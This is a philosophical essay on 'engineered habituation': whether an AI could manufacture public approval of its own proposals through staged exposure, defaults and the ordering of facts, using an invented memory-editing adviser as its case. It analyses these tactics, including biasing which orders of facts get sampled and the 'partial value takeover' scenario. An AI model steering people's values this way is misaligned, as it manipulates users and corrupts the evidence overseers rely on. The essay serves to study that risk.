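# Engineered habituation: could an AI manufacture acceptance of its own proposals, and would that be manipulation?

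## What it would mean for an AI to engineer acceptance

Engineered habituation means arranging what people encounter, in what order, and what the default is, so that they come to accept an option the arranger proposes. Employers, ministries and advertisers can all do this, but it raises a particular problem for artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers want AI systems to act on human values, and an obvious way for a system to check its understanding of those values is to ask people whether they approve of its proposals. If the same system also shapes how people come to feel about its proposals, it can increase their approval without having understood their values correctly.

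Engineered habituation has three parts. First, a proposer, here an AI system, puts forward an option. Second, the proposer controls how people encounter that option, including which version they see first, how often it comes up, and what happens to those who do nothing. Third, the proposer, or whoever relies on it, cites the resulting approval as evidence of what people value.

The schedule usually uses staged exposure, in which the AI introduces a proposal in steps planned in advance, each close to what people already accept. This draws on two tendencies that psychologists have studied for decades. Under the mere exposure effect, people come to like something more as they encounter it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about it. Under the default effect, people tend to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing.

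An AI that must justify its actions by pointing to human values has to argue that people valued what it proposed all along. Most marketing involves no such claim. A drinks company can run the same advertisement all summer to increase sales without arguing that the public always valued the drink.

Engineered habituation differs from argument, though the two often occur together. An argument gives a person a reason she can examine and answer, and it ought to stop persuading her if she finds a flaw, whereas repetition gives her nothing to answer. Real schedules of exposure are hard to judge because they will contain good arguments as well. A true story about a patient, for example, is both information and one more exposure. Habituation also differs from deception, which plants false beliefs, because a schedule can work through selection and timing even when every statement in it is true. It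 differs from coercion, which threatens people or closes off their alternatives, because a default leaves the alternatives open to anyone who will fill in the form.

Acclimatization is the general name for coming to accept an option by living with it, whether or not the process was fair. People got used to anaesthetics, cremation and telephones ringing on trains. Many parties pushed for and against these things, but no single party set the order in which everyone else encountered them.

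### An invented case: the memory adviser

A hypothetical AI health adviser, consulted by millions of people, proposes making the editing of painful memories routine. Clinics would dull or remove the memory of a death or an assault for anyone who wanted it. In a first survey, 20% of people approve. Over the next three years, the adviser starts bringing stories about the practice into its conversations, then recommends a narrow medical use for patients disabled by a traumatic memory, and finally persuades grief clinics to make editing the default, so that bereaved patients receive the procedure unless they decline. In a second survey with the same wording, 60% approve. The adviser concludes that people value relief from painful memories more than keeping them, and that they needed time to see this.

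We assume that the stories are true, that the adviser conceals no known risk, and that any patient really can decline. The adviser may be right that memory editing is a good idea, but nothing in the case settles that.

If the two surveys reached the same people, at least 40 in every 100 changed their answer. Some may have learned something from the narrow medical use, for instance that editing one memory leaves the others intact, which a sceptic could respect as a reason. Others may simply have stopped finding the idea strange. Their approval is manufactured acceptance, meaning that the proposer's arrangement produced it rather than anything they learned or reasoned. The figure of 60 includes both groups, and it doesn't show how many people in either group endorse memory editing, meaning that they would stand by their approval on reflection.

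Approval is evidence that people value a practice only to the extent that it is more likely when they value the practice than when they don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that when nobody arranges anything, a practice people value reaches 60 per cent approval within three years 8 times out of 10, and one they don't value does so 2 times out of 10. An observer who started at even odds should then take the second survey as raising the odds to 4 to 1 that people value the practice. If the proposer's schedule instead brings both kinds of practice to 60 per cent 9 times out of 10, the same survey leaves the odds even. With a weaker schedule that succeeds 9 times out of 10 for valued practices and 5 times out of 10 for the rest, the odds become 9 to 5, so the survey is still weak evidence. The better a proposer is at winning approval whether or not people value the practice, the less anyone,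 including the proposer, can learn from its approval figures.

### Value extrapolation and the CEV formula

An AI developer could respond by telling the system to ignore approval and work from people's existing values instead. But those values may not apply in any definite way to options nobody has faced. The usual answer is value extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer.

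The best-known version comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper might advise Fred, open the boxes for him, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. All of these options, which are Yudkowsky's, leave Fred's wish for a diamond unchanged. His list does not include spending some months teaching Fred to be content with an empty box, which would leave Fred equally satisfied.

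Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to the whole species: the AI is to act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree on. Yudkowsky defines it in a formula that he calls poetic, and then explains it phrase by phrase. CEV is what people would wish if they

- "knew more": they had the relevant facts, such as which box holds the diamond;
- "thought faster": they had reached the conclusions that more time or a better mind would bring. A man with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler one;
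- "were more the people we wished we were": they had shed the desires they disown. Fred has decided to kill Steve and offers a public-spirited reason, but his motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan;
- "had grown up farther together": they had developed in one another's company, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

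The rest of the formula sets out what the AI should do with the results. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", but where humanity's course depends on choices people have yet to make, it should keep the options open and wait. It should act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This differs from a vote because the strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it. A firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Under the closing phrases, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", people's own wishes determine which of their desires the procedure should count, and the procedure can rewrite itself.

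By this standard, 60 approvals in 100 would not justify routine memory editing, even if nobody had engineered those approvals. The other 40 people are unpersuaded, and some of them may hold their view far more firmly than the majority does. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require much more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants it to stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

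Under CEV, an AI would predict what people would want under better conditions. The memory adviser instead changed the conditions and waited to see what people then wanted. It might defend itself by saying that three years of stories and clinics let people know more and grow up farther together. The formula alone does not refute that defence, because it does not specify which experiences count as growing up and which merely wear people down. It does leave room for the distinction, since Yudkowsky allows that people's extrapolated wishes might reject some social influences, such as trash television, as not worth extrapolating.

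### Why new options are the hard ones

People judge familiar options from long experience, their own and other people's, so a campaign to make them like toothache would fail. They have no such experience with a new option, so their first few encounters with it do much to shape their opinion.

In Yudkowsky's extreme example, Fred now comes from a community of hunter-gatherers that has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of teaching to answer, and he would have to learn new skills and face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He would write different code depending on how he developed, and it is an open question whether the Fred of today would recognise any of these future selves as himself. But he already has some relevant values. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system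 with paperclips, though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

Two of the measures Yudkowsky provisionally introduces bear directly on engineered habituation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain that wish to the person as she is now.

High spread gives power to whoever chooses the path. One woman might first hear of memory editing from a soldier who can sleep again, while another first hears of it from a man who no longer remembers his brother's funeral. If each woman's final verdict depends on which story she heard first, this is order dependence, and a proposer who chooses the order is choosing among verdicts that the same person could sincerely have reached. The second survey would then appear to show convergence, even though the people surveyed could have reached quite different verdicts. CEV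 called for leaving the options open in that situation.

Distance has a weakness too, because it is measured from the present self, which staged exposure changes. At the start of the three years, routine memory editing might lie at what Yudkowsky calls medium distance for most people, who would accept it only after extended education and argument. By the end it lies at short distance, and they agree readily once someone explains it, though the procedure is the same. A cautious developer might tell an AI to act only on wishes that people would readily recognise as their own, and the AI could obey at every step and still lead the public to accept something far from their original views. Yudkowsky offers a firm rule for people who help others, which is that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter. That rule protects the 40 who still object, but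 not anyone whose disagreement has worn off.

### From the manufacture of consent to the patient superintelligence

The worry is older than AI. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in his book *Public Opinion* (1922). He thought it was an old art that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved, and he doubted that the usual theory of democracy, in which public opinion forms spontaneously, could still hold after that improvement. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, was more optimistic in his essay "The Engineering of Consent" (1947). He treated winning support as a technical job that began with research on the audience and moved on to careful planning of themes and timing, and he regarded the freedom to persuade as part of democracy. Both men were thinking of consent as something a government or company needs in order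 to act, and neither was trying to build a machine that would learn its goals from the consent it obtained.

Online discussion of CEV later applied the same idea to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Suppose such a system works out humanity's CEV correctly and then asks humanity to ratify the plan. People would probably refuse, because a plan that reflects what wiser people would want is likely to contain things that present people say they abhor. Even a friendly public would ask for so many amendments that nothing survived. One reply was that the system would proceed gradually. It need not lie, threaten anyone, get anyone addicted or leave anything out. It could explain the strangest parts by analogy, or present them at the end of a long introduction in which every step was small enough to follow. A sceptic in the discussion accepted that this would succeed, but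 pointed out that a ban on lies and threats does not exclude methods that would horrify people if they had ever thought of them. The sceptic was unsure whether such horror is a good enough reason to forbid a method. This doubt is serious because, in this scenario, the plan really is what people would want on reflection.

Requiring consent does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a system that can pursue its goal only with human agreement has a reason to get good at obtaining that agreement. CEV's requirement that wishes cohere raises the same problem. If a system applies that requirement to the wishes people actually express, it can meet it by waiting for agreement or by producing it.

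An AI need not be superintelligent or hide what it is doing to engineer acceptance of its proposals. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that is too weak to seize power and has unusual tastes, such as wanting red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could make flags and slang that people enjoy using. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could take its values for granted in conversation, or hint that elites share them. The essay argues that for a wide range of AI systems this would be likely to work better than hiding and waiting for a chance to take over. It also suggests that the result might be harmless if people lose nothing they care about, but catastrophic if they do. In these scenarios, the AI is the proposer and has a good deal of control over people's exposure to what it proposes. They become engineered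 habituation in the full sense when somebody then surveys the public, finds that people like stripes, and treats this as a discovery about human values.

Three questions remain about the memory adviser and systems like it. The first is whether an AI could do what the adviser did. The rise from 20 to 60 in 100 is invented, and we would need experiments to learn how far exposure and defaults really move people. Experiments exist for present AI systems, but there are only arguments about a system that could manage a whole public's experience over three years. The second is whether it would be manipulation, given that the adviser told no lies and took away no options, and that some of the people who changed their minds had good reasons to. The third is how anyone could tell, from outside and perhaps years later, which of the 60 had learned something and which had only got used to the idea.

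## The view that acceptance counts if it survives informed reflection

A defender of the memory adviser can argue that how it won people's acceptance doesn't matter. On this view, acceptance counts as evidence of what people value if they would keep it after learning the facts and thinking clearly about them. Philosophers have developed several versions of this test since the 1970s, and CEV relies on a very similar one.

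### Why the origin of a preference might not matter

Every preference has a history that its holder did not choose. A man who learned to cook at nineteen to impress a girl may still enjoy cooking at fifty, and nobody thinks his enjoyment is fake. If an unflattering origin were enough to discredit a preference, few preferences would survive, and even the dislike of manipulation might be discredited.

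On this view, how a person came to accept something matters, but the person decides how much. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. Her passion comes from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers, and if she knew this she would reject it. The cook would not mind the same sort of discovery.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea a structure in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have desires about their own desires, and Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on some other desire. The other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it began to fade. This willing addict has made the craving his own, and Frankfurt later argued that how a person came to identify with a desire has no bearing on whether he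 acts on it freely. A widow who approves of memory editing and is glad that she does would pass Frankfurt's test, but she would fail it if she noticed that her old horror of it had gone and wished she had it back.

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed a test called "cognitive psychotherapy" that, unlike Frankfurt's, requires a person to learn something. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a person who draws on the science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic. She repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of information that could have a specific effect on her desires, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt called this reflection value-free because it excludes praise, blame, rewards and the prestige of whoever supplies the facts. A patient who dreads memory editing because she confuses it with lobotomy should lose her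 dread this way. The process should also remove a patient's enthusiasm if it depends on the belief that memory editing would end her grief altogether.

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, treated the informed self as an adviser. In the definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The second "want" belongs to his actual self, whose needs may differ from those of his informed self. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but she would want her lost self to carry one. Similarly, a fully informed widow might be calm enough not to need memory editing, but Railton's definition depends on whether she would want it for her actual self, who cannot sleep.

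These accounts explain how people can be wrong about their own good without appealing to anyone else's values. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. By her own standards, getting her wish would not benefit her.

### The verdict on the memory adviser

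This view suits value extrapolation because an AI that must apply people's values to new options needs something to predict, and "what they would want if they knew more" gives it a target that its builders don't have to fill in with their own opinions. In the CEV formula, "knew more" corresponds to Brandt's and Railton's tests, and "were more the people we wished we were" corresponds to Frankfurt's. The writer Gwern, in the online essay *Against utilitarianism*, thinks CEV is similar enough to Brandt's theory that an objection to the theory may also apply to CEV.

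On this view, the 60 approvals in the second survey count if those people would still approve after learning how the adviser got them to approve. They would have to learn about the whole schedule, including why the stories came before the clinics and why the adviser wanted a default that most grieving people would never get round to refusing. Suppose 45 of the 60 still approve after learning this and thinking it over for some months. The adviser may then cite only those 45. At least 25 of them did not approve in the first survey, but that does not count against them, because an approval that was manufactured at first can become an endorsement.

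The same test applies to the 40 objectors and to the 80 people who withheld approval at the start, some of whom may only have been reacting to the strangeness of the idea. The view gives no special standing to opinions held before the schedule began. This is a strength, because people are often grateful for having changed their minds. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reach far enough to reveal which of today's normal practices people will come to regard as crimes, and one of his candidates is keeping chimpanzees in cages.

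But disclosure is a weaker check than it looks. A woman who now believes that editing painful memories is humane will judge the schedule by that belief, and may well be thankful for it. Carlsmith argues more generally that a process that changes people can easily lead them to approve of it. Someone who could brainwash a man into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

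Frankfurt's version faces a related objection. Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have authority over the desire it concerns, since both are just desires. A schedule of exposure can also shape these higher-level desires. If everyone in the adviser's stories who accepts memory editing is kind and modern, listeners may come to want to be the sort of person who accepts it.

Brandt's version has a more awkward problem, because his test consists of repetition. He expected desires based on a mistaken association to fade as the person kept rehearsing the facts, but he worried that too much else would fade as well, such as a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother. His answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this answer because "would" still leaves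 Brandt relying on imagined outcomes. That seems too quick, since a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that merely could. The greater difficulty is that Brandt's test detects only desires that repetition weakens. Approval that grew out of familiarity may survive, because vividly picturing the procedure many times is also a way of getting used to it.

### How the order of the facts can settle the verdict

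The main objection does not depend on any one version of the test. It runs as follows:

1. Informed reflection requires exposure. A person cannot weigh a fact she has never met, and she can learn some things about an experience only by having it.
2. Exposure always has an order and a manner. The facts reach her in some sequence, in words or in pictures.
3. The order and manner can affect what she ends up valuing, as well as how quickly she gets there.
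4. The same person, with the same facts, could therefore reach opposite verdicts and stand by either one on reflection.
5. To call one order the right one, somebody has to make a judgement of value, and value judgements are what the procedure was supposed to deliver.

If all five steps hold, then in some cases there is no single answer to what would survive informed reflection, and whoever chooses the order determines the answer.

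Velleman's objection to Brandt concerns how facts are presented. The same fact can be represented in many ways, which can move people differently, and requiring vividness does not settle which one to use. Loeb raises a similar objection. Vividness may even favour one side, because a film can show a soldier sleeping through the night for the first time in years, but it is hard to film a man not remembering a funeral.

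Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. His argument, in Gwern's outline, concerns how an informed judge could learn what different lives are like:

- If she does not live them, she may miss what only experience can reveal.
- If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, each life colours the next. After forty years as a surgeon she cannot enter a monastery as a novice would.
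- If she forgets each life before starting another, she judges every life from inside it. Her judgements may then conflict, with no agreed way to combine them.

Memory editing is an unusually clear case of the problem. A woman who keeps a painful memory for ten years can still have it removed afterwards, but if she has it removed first, she cannot find out what those ten years would have been like with it unless someone can put it back. The forgetful judge would also need something close to memory editing, the very procedure whose value is in dispute.

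Sobel also doubts that the ideal judge would value things in a recognisable way. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that our capacity to value as we do depends partly on certain limits, which full information removes. Grief for a brother may depend on having had only a few people to love, so a judge who had lived a million lives might not feel it.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) discusses choices that would change the chooser. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates this with ice cream. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone choosing between a life spent caring about other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that no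 independent personality remained to prefer either. Rosati also doubts that a person must care what such an adviser wants for her. A woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that such a being is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and not to those that require only what she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends even the accounts that require full knowledge. He argues that a person's ideals about whom to become are already among the motives from which her informed self would judge.

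Both replies have some force against Rosati, but neither removes the dependence on order. A person still learns even a modest set of facts in some order, and what she can understand depends on what she has already understood. The order may also change her ideals.

Carlsmith's essay gives the clearest case for step 4. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and a better vision of life afterwards. It is unclear whether informed reflection includes reading the book. Carlsmith adds that order could matter even for someone who eventually reads every book and has every experience, so complete information would not solve the problem.

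A remark by the philosopher David Enoch, which Gwern quotes, supports step 5. People check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter, because any reading would be correct. Similarly, someone who holds that a person's informed verdict *makes* a thing good for her has no separate fact against which to check the conditions of reflection. A believer in independent moral truth can say that the right order is whichever one leads to the truth. But then approval is only evidence of that truth, and an AI would need some other way to recognise the truth.

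### The same facts in two orders

Marta, an invented patient, is making up her mind about memory editing and has two facts to consider. A soldier who had a memory dulled can sleep again. Another man had his memory of his brother's funeral removed, and now their sister is the only person who remembers it. Heard alone, the soldier's case would change Marta's approval by +1 and the sister's by −1. But whichever she hears first gives her an idea of what the procedure is, and she fits the other into that idea, so it moves her only half as far.

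- Soldier first: 1 − ½ = +½, and Marta approves.
- Sister first: −1 + ½ = −½, and Marta rejects it.

In both cases she knows both facts and can repeat them accurately. If she heard the soldier first, she accepts the sister's loneliness as a downside of a good treatment, but if she heard about the sister first, she sees the soldier as a sad exception to a good rule. Going over the facts again doesn't change her view, because she interprets them in light of it.

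A defender of the reflective test could say that the discount is a bias and that a clear thinker would give both facts their full weight. The order of the facts would then make no difference, but the sum would be 1 − 1 = 0, so Marta would reach no verdict.

The example works because the two facts are evenly matched. If the soldier's relief counted for 3 and the sister's loss for 1, Marta would approve in either order, with totals of 2½ and ½. Order is much more likely to change the verdict on close questions than on lopsided ones, and we can't tell from the arithmetic how many real questions are close.

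### Counting only verdicts that hold across many orders

The natural fix is to count a verdict only if the person would reach it after weighing the considerations in many different orders. Marta's approval then counts in the lopsided case, and neither verdict counts in the even case. Carlsmith offers some support for this. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium, even if they disagree about a great deal else. Where nearly all of them agree, he can treat acting against their shared view as a mistake.

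When a person's informed selves disagree, the repair gives no answer, but this need not be a flaw. A commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that if some of those selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. A good definition of baldness also leaves some cases undecided. Gwern's own reply is that Sobel's argument assumes a judge who never errs. Any moral theory would fail by that standard, and without the assumption an ordinary, fallible judge is enough.

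That is a fair answer to Sobel, who was writing about the nature of a good life, but it is less reassuring when the proposer has an interest in the result. A schedule can push everyone's errors in the same direction, so they would not cancel out over a large population as scattered errors tend to.

Counting across orders also has problems. Someone must decide which sequences qualify as reflection, since some, such as those that include a blow to the head, clearly do not. Someone must also decide when reflection should stop. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, then asks why it should not be a hundred copies and a billion years. The rule will also most often give no answer about new options, where people have little experience to keep their opinions steady and an AI most needs guidance.

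A worse difficulty is that a verdict might hold whatever order the person hears things in, either because it is right for them or because some influence is strong enough to win from any starting point. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea that captures every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. The test would therefore catch a weak manipulator whose stories succeed only when they come first, but miss an overwhelming one.

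### Spread, muddle and distance

CEV has its own way to handle extrapolations that diverge. Yudkowsky adds a third quantity, muddle, to the quantities of spread and distance. He calls all three ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

**Spread**, the unpredictability of a wish, can be expressed as a probability. A man may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute today. If Marta is equally likely to hear either story first, her spread on memory editing is as wide as it can be.

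**Muddle** is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, a man would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. A patient is muddled in this sense if she begs to lose a memory and then, once it is gone, begs to have it back. More facts might not help her, because she may already know that she will regret either choice.

**Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now, and it also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance she would agree at once, at medium distance she would agree after long argument, and at long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

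All three weaken the reasons for doing something more quickly than the reasons against doing it. Yudkowsky supposes an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, if half of the possible orders end in approval of memory editing and half in horror, an AI should not make it the default in grief clinics, and it should treat the horror as a serious warning.

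This is a better response to order dependence than picking an order and hoping it is the right one, but Yudkowsky weakens it later in the same paper. He reclassifies the rules that tie action to agreement as optional features of a pleasant world, which the AI's starting procedure need not contain, because he had come to fear that they would require unrealistic unanimity before anyone could improve on the programmers' first attempt. He also concedes that different reasonable definitions of volition, used as starting points, might settle into different final definitions, each self-consistent, which would make the choice of procedure another source of order dependence.

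### When the AI chooses which orders to try

Counting across orders and measuring spread both require a sample of orders, because nobody can try them all. Suppose Marta now has four facts to hear, two in favour and two against. The facts are equally strong, but each moves her half as far as the one before. The first fact outweighs the other three together, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ is less than 1, so 12 of the 24 possible orders end in approval and 12 in rejection.

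If an outsider draws ten orders at random, allowing repeats, all ten will end in approval about once in a thousand tries. An AI that chooses the orders can get ten approvals every time, and then report that Marta's view is stable and her spread close to zero. It could do this without intending to cheat. For example, it might always begin with the narrow medical use because that is the easiest part to explain, as any good teacher might.

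Drawing the order at random removes this problem only if the AI did not also write the list of facts. If the list has three stories of relief and one of loss, all true, 18 of the 24 possible orders end in approval. The AI could also balance the list but make the films about relief better than the films about loss.

The adviser could also influence Marta before the test begins. Suppose three years of its stories have already left her leaning towards approval by 1 when she hears the same two facts. If she hears the soldier's story first, she ends at 1 + 1 − ½ = 1½. If she hears the sister's first, she ends at 1 − 1 + ½ = ½. She approves either way, so an honest outsider who tried both orders would find no spread in her verdicts, although three years earlier her verdict would have depended on the order.

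To detect this, the test would have to start from Marta as she was before the schedule. Nobody can return her to that state, and an AI could only simulate her from whatever it knew of her then. Outsiders would have to trust that simulation, which the proposer would be running. Yudkowsky warns that calling something a procedure for extrapolating volition does not make it one, and gives the example of a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. That substitution might be easy to spot, but a slightly too agreeable model of Marta would be much harder to catch, because the real Marta, after three years of stories, would agree with it.

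## The view that acceptance is void when the process took control from the person

Another way to judge acceptance is by how people came to it. Asking what they would accept on reflection is a poor test if the schedule has already changed them. On this view, Marta's approval of memory editing does not count as evidence if the adviser, rather than Marta, controlled the change in her attitude, even if she is happy with the result or can defend it well.

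### Three ways to come to love jazz

The AI researcher Nora Ammann has proposed a standard of this kind. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* summarizes her argument that people's values change over their lives, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect them. She concludes that developers should avoid building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. For example, an AI adviser that refused to discuss memory editing, to avoid influencing anyone, might prevent a legitimate change in people's views.

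Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gets and uses its power. A legitimate government can have bad policies. In the same way, Ammann asks how a change in values came about and sets aside whether the new values are better, because a change in values also changes the standard by which the person would judge it. She gives three examples of people who come to love jazz.

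- Daniel dozes off at a concert that a friend takes him to, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as his friend does.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering substances to make its members love it too.
- Finley has no opinion of jazz. A recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows each user, serves up a lot of videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

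All three end up with the same taste, yet most people would object to how Elsa acquired it and not to how Daniel did. Ammann explains this by how far each of them directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then wore down her ability to choose. Ammann counts Finley's case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The videos arrived without any effort on Finley's part, the company picked them mainly to make money, and such sites can be compulsive, but all of this is far milder than what the cult did. Ammann also allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

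Daniel doesn't appreciate jazz yet, so appreciation can't be his reason for listening to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change people so much that they cannot choose them rationally in the ordinary way, because they would judge the choice differently before and after the experience. Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, thinks people can pursue new values rationally by acting on proleptic reasons. These rest on a value that the person can't yet fully see, of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". Daniel can direct a change towards a value he does not have because he knows that his grasp of jazz is poor and is trying to improve it.

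A widow might approach memory editing as Daniel approached jazz. She dreads the procedure but suspects that it would let her remember her husband as he lived instead of how he died, so she asks questions and seeks out former patients, including unhappy ones. If she ends up approving, she meets Ammann's standard about as well as anyone could. But an adviser could use one well-chosen story to give a woman who had never thought about memory editing an inkling of its value, and her search from then on might look just like the widow's. Getting a proleptic reason from someone else can't be enough to spoil it, because Daniel got his from a friend. However, the friend did not go on to pick every record Daniel heard, whereas the adviser might keep choosing what the woman hears about memory editing.

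### Being free to stop

The memory adviser is closest to Finley's recommender, except that it aims for a particular result. Marta controls what happens to her memories because she can refuse the procedure at every stage, but she has much less control over how her opinion of memory editing changes. She can't ask for the stories to stop if she doesn't know that they form a series. The 45 people who still approve after learning about the whole schedule do not pass Ammann's test merely by approving, because they learned of it after the change was over, too late to redirect it.

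Ammann's standard concerns whether a change is acceptable, and a fairly short further argument is needed to conclude that the resulting approval is not evidence. Marta's decision to keep going is some evidence of what she values if she could have turned back whenever she disliked what she was finding. If she could not, she would probably have ended up approving anyway, so her approval is little evidence of her values.

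The freedom to stop may not be enough, though. A reader of Ammann's work raised the case of Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a mass murderer. He might reasonably take one, since the money could do a lot of good. But he would then mind murder slightly less when considering a second pill, and less again with each pill after that. Nobody forces him to continue and he remains able to stop, but he gradually loses the wish to.

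Staged exposure can work on Marta in the same way, since each step makes the next one seem less strange. Gandhi could protect himself by signing an agreement in advance that limits him to one pill. The same reader pointed out that the later Gandhi may object to the agreement, and it is not obvious that the earlier one should win. Still, the idea suggests a stricter version of Ammann's test. People would need the chance, before the schedule began, to say how far it could go without asking them again.

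### Three theories of manipulation

Most rules about AI influence contain the word "manipulation", though Ammann's standard does not, and philosophers disagree about what it means. Their theories are easiest to compare on two versions of the adviser's schedule that differ only in whether the plan is disclosed. In the secret version, patients come across the stories, the narrow medical use and the new default as if by chance. In the published version, the adviser posts the whole plan before the first story appears, including the order of the steps, their purpose and the approval it expects, and reminds every user of the plan.

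Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In their definition, quoted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a manipulator influences someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls this the most influential view in the field. Researchers still build on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

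In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he considers ideal for that person, and he can do this without lying. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. On Noggle's theory, this is trickery if the speaker knows that the fear he is causing is out of proportion to the danger.

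Michael Klenk argues in "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2022) that indifference distinguishes a manipulator. The manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what the manipulator wants.

| Theory | Secret schedule | Published schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation, for people who know about the schedule |
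| Trickery | Manipulation if, by the adviser's own standards, the resulting attitudes are mistaken | The same |
| Indifference | Manipulation if the adviser would have used it whether or not it gave people reasons | The same |

Publishing the plan therefore settles the matter only on the hidden-influence theory, and even then it is unclear how much a person must know. Marta may have read the plan and forgotten it by the time she hears about the soldier. Or she may recognise his story as step one without knowing that repetition alone can make a thing more likeable. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems in general. People may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. Whether knowing about an influence weakens it is a separate, empirical question.

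The trickery theory has an odd implication when the adviser is sincere. If the adviser sees people's initial horror as a plain mistake, like a fear of harmless spiders, and runs the schedule to correct it, then by its own standards it is moving the levers towards their ideal settings. The theory therefore implies that it manipulates nobody, even if it acts in secret, and that a confident enough adviser could never manipulate anyone. One could avoid this by measuring the settings against the correct standard instead of the adviser's, but then we would have to know whether the horror really is a mistake before we could tell whether the schedule was manipulation. People's approval was supposed to help us answer that question. It is also far from clear that an AI system has standards of the sort Noggle's theory requires.

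Klenk's theory fits engineered habituation best, because its verdict depends on why the proposer chose the method. The verdict can also differ from step to step. The adviser might begin with the narrow medical use because the evidence there is clearest, which helps patients to judge. The default in grief clinics is harder to defend, since it gives a bereaved man no reason to have his memory edited and works because he is unlikely to fill in a form. A simple check would be whether the adviser tells a story that informs people well but lowers approval, such as that of the sister who alone remembers the funeral. The theory's weakness is that outsiders have to find out why the adviser chose its methods.

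### Whether manipulation requires intent

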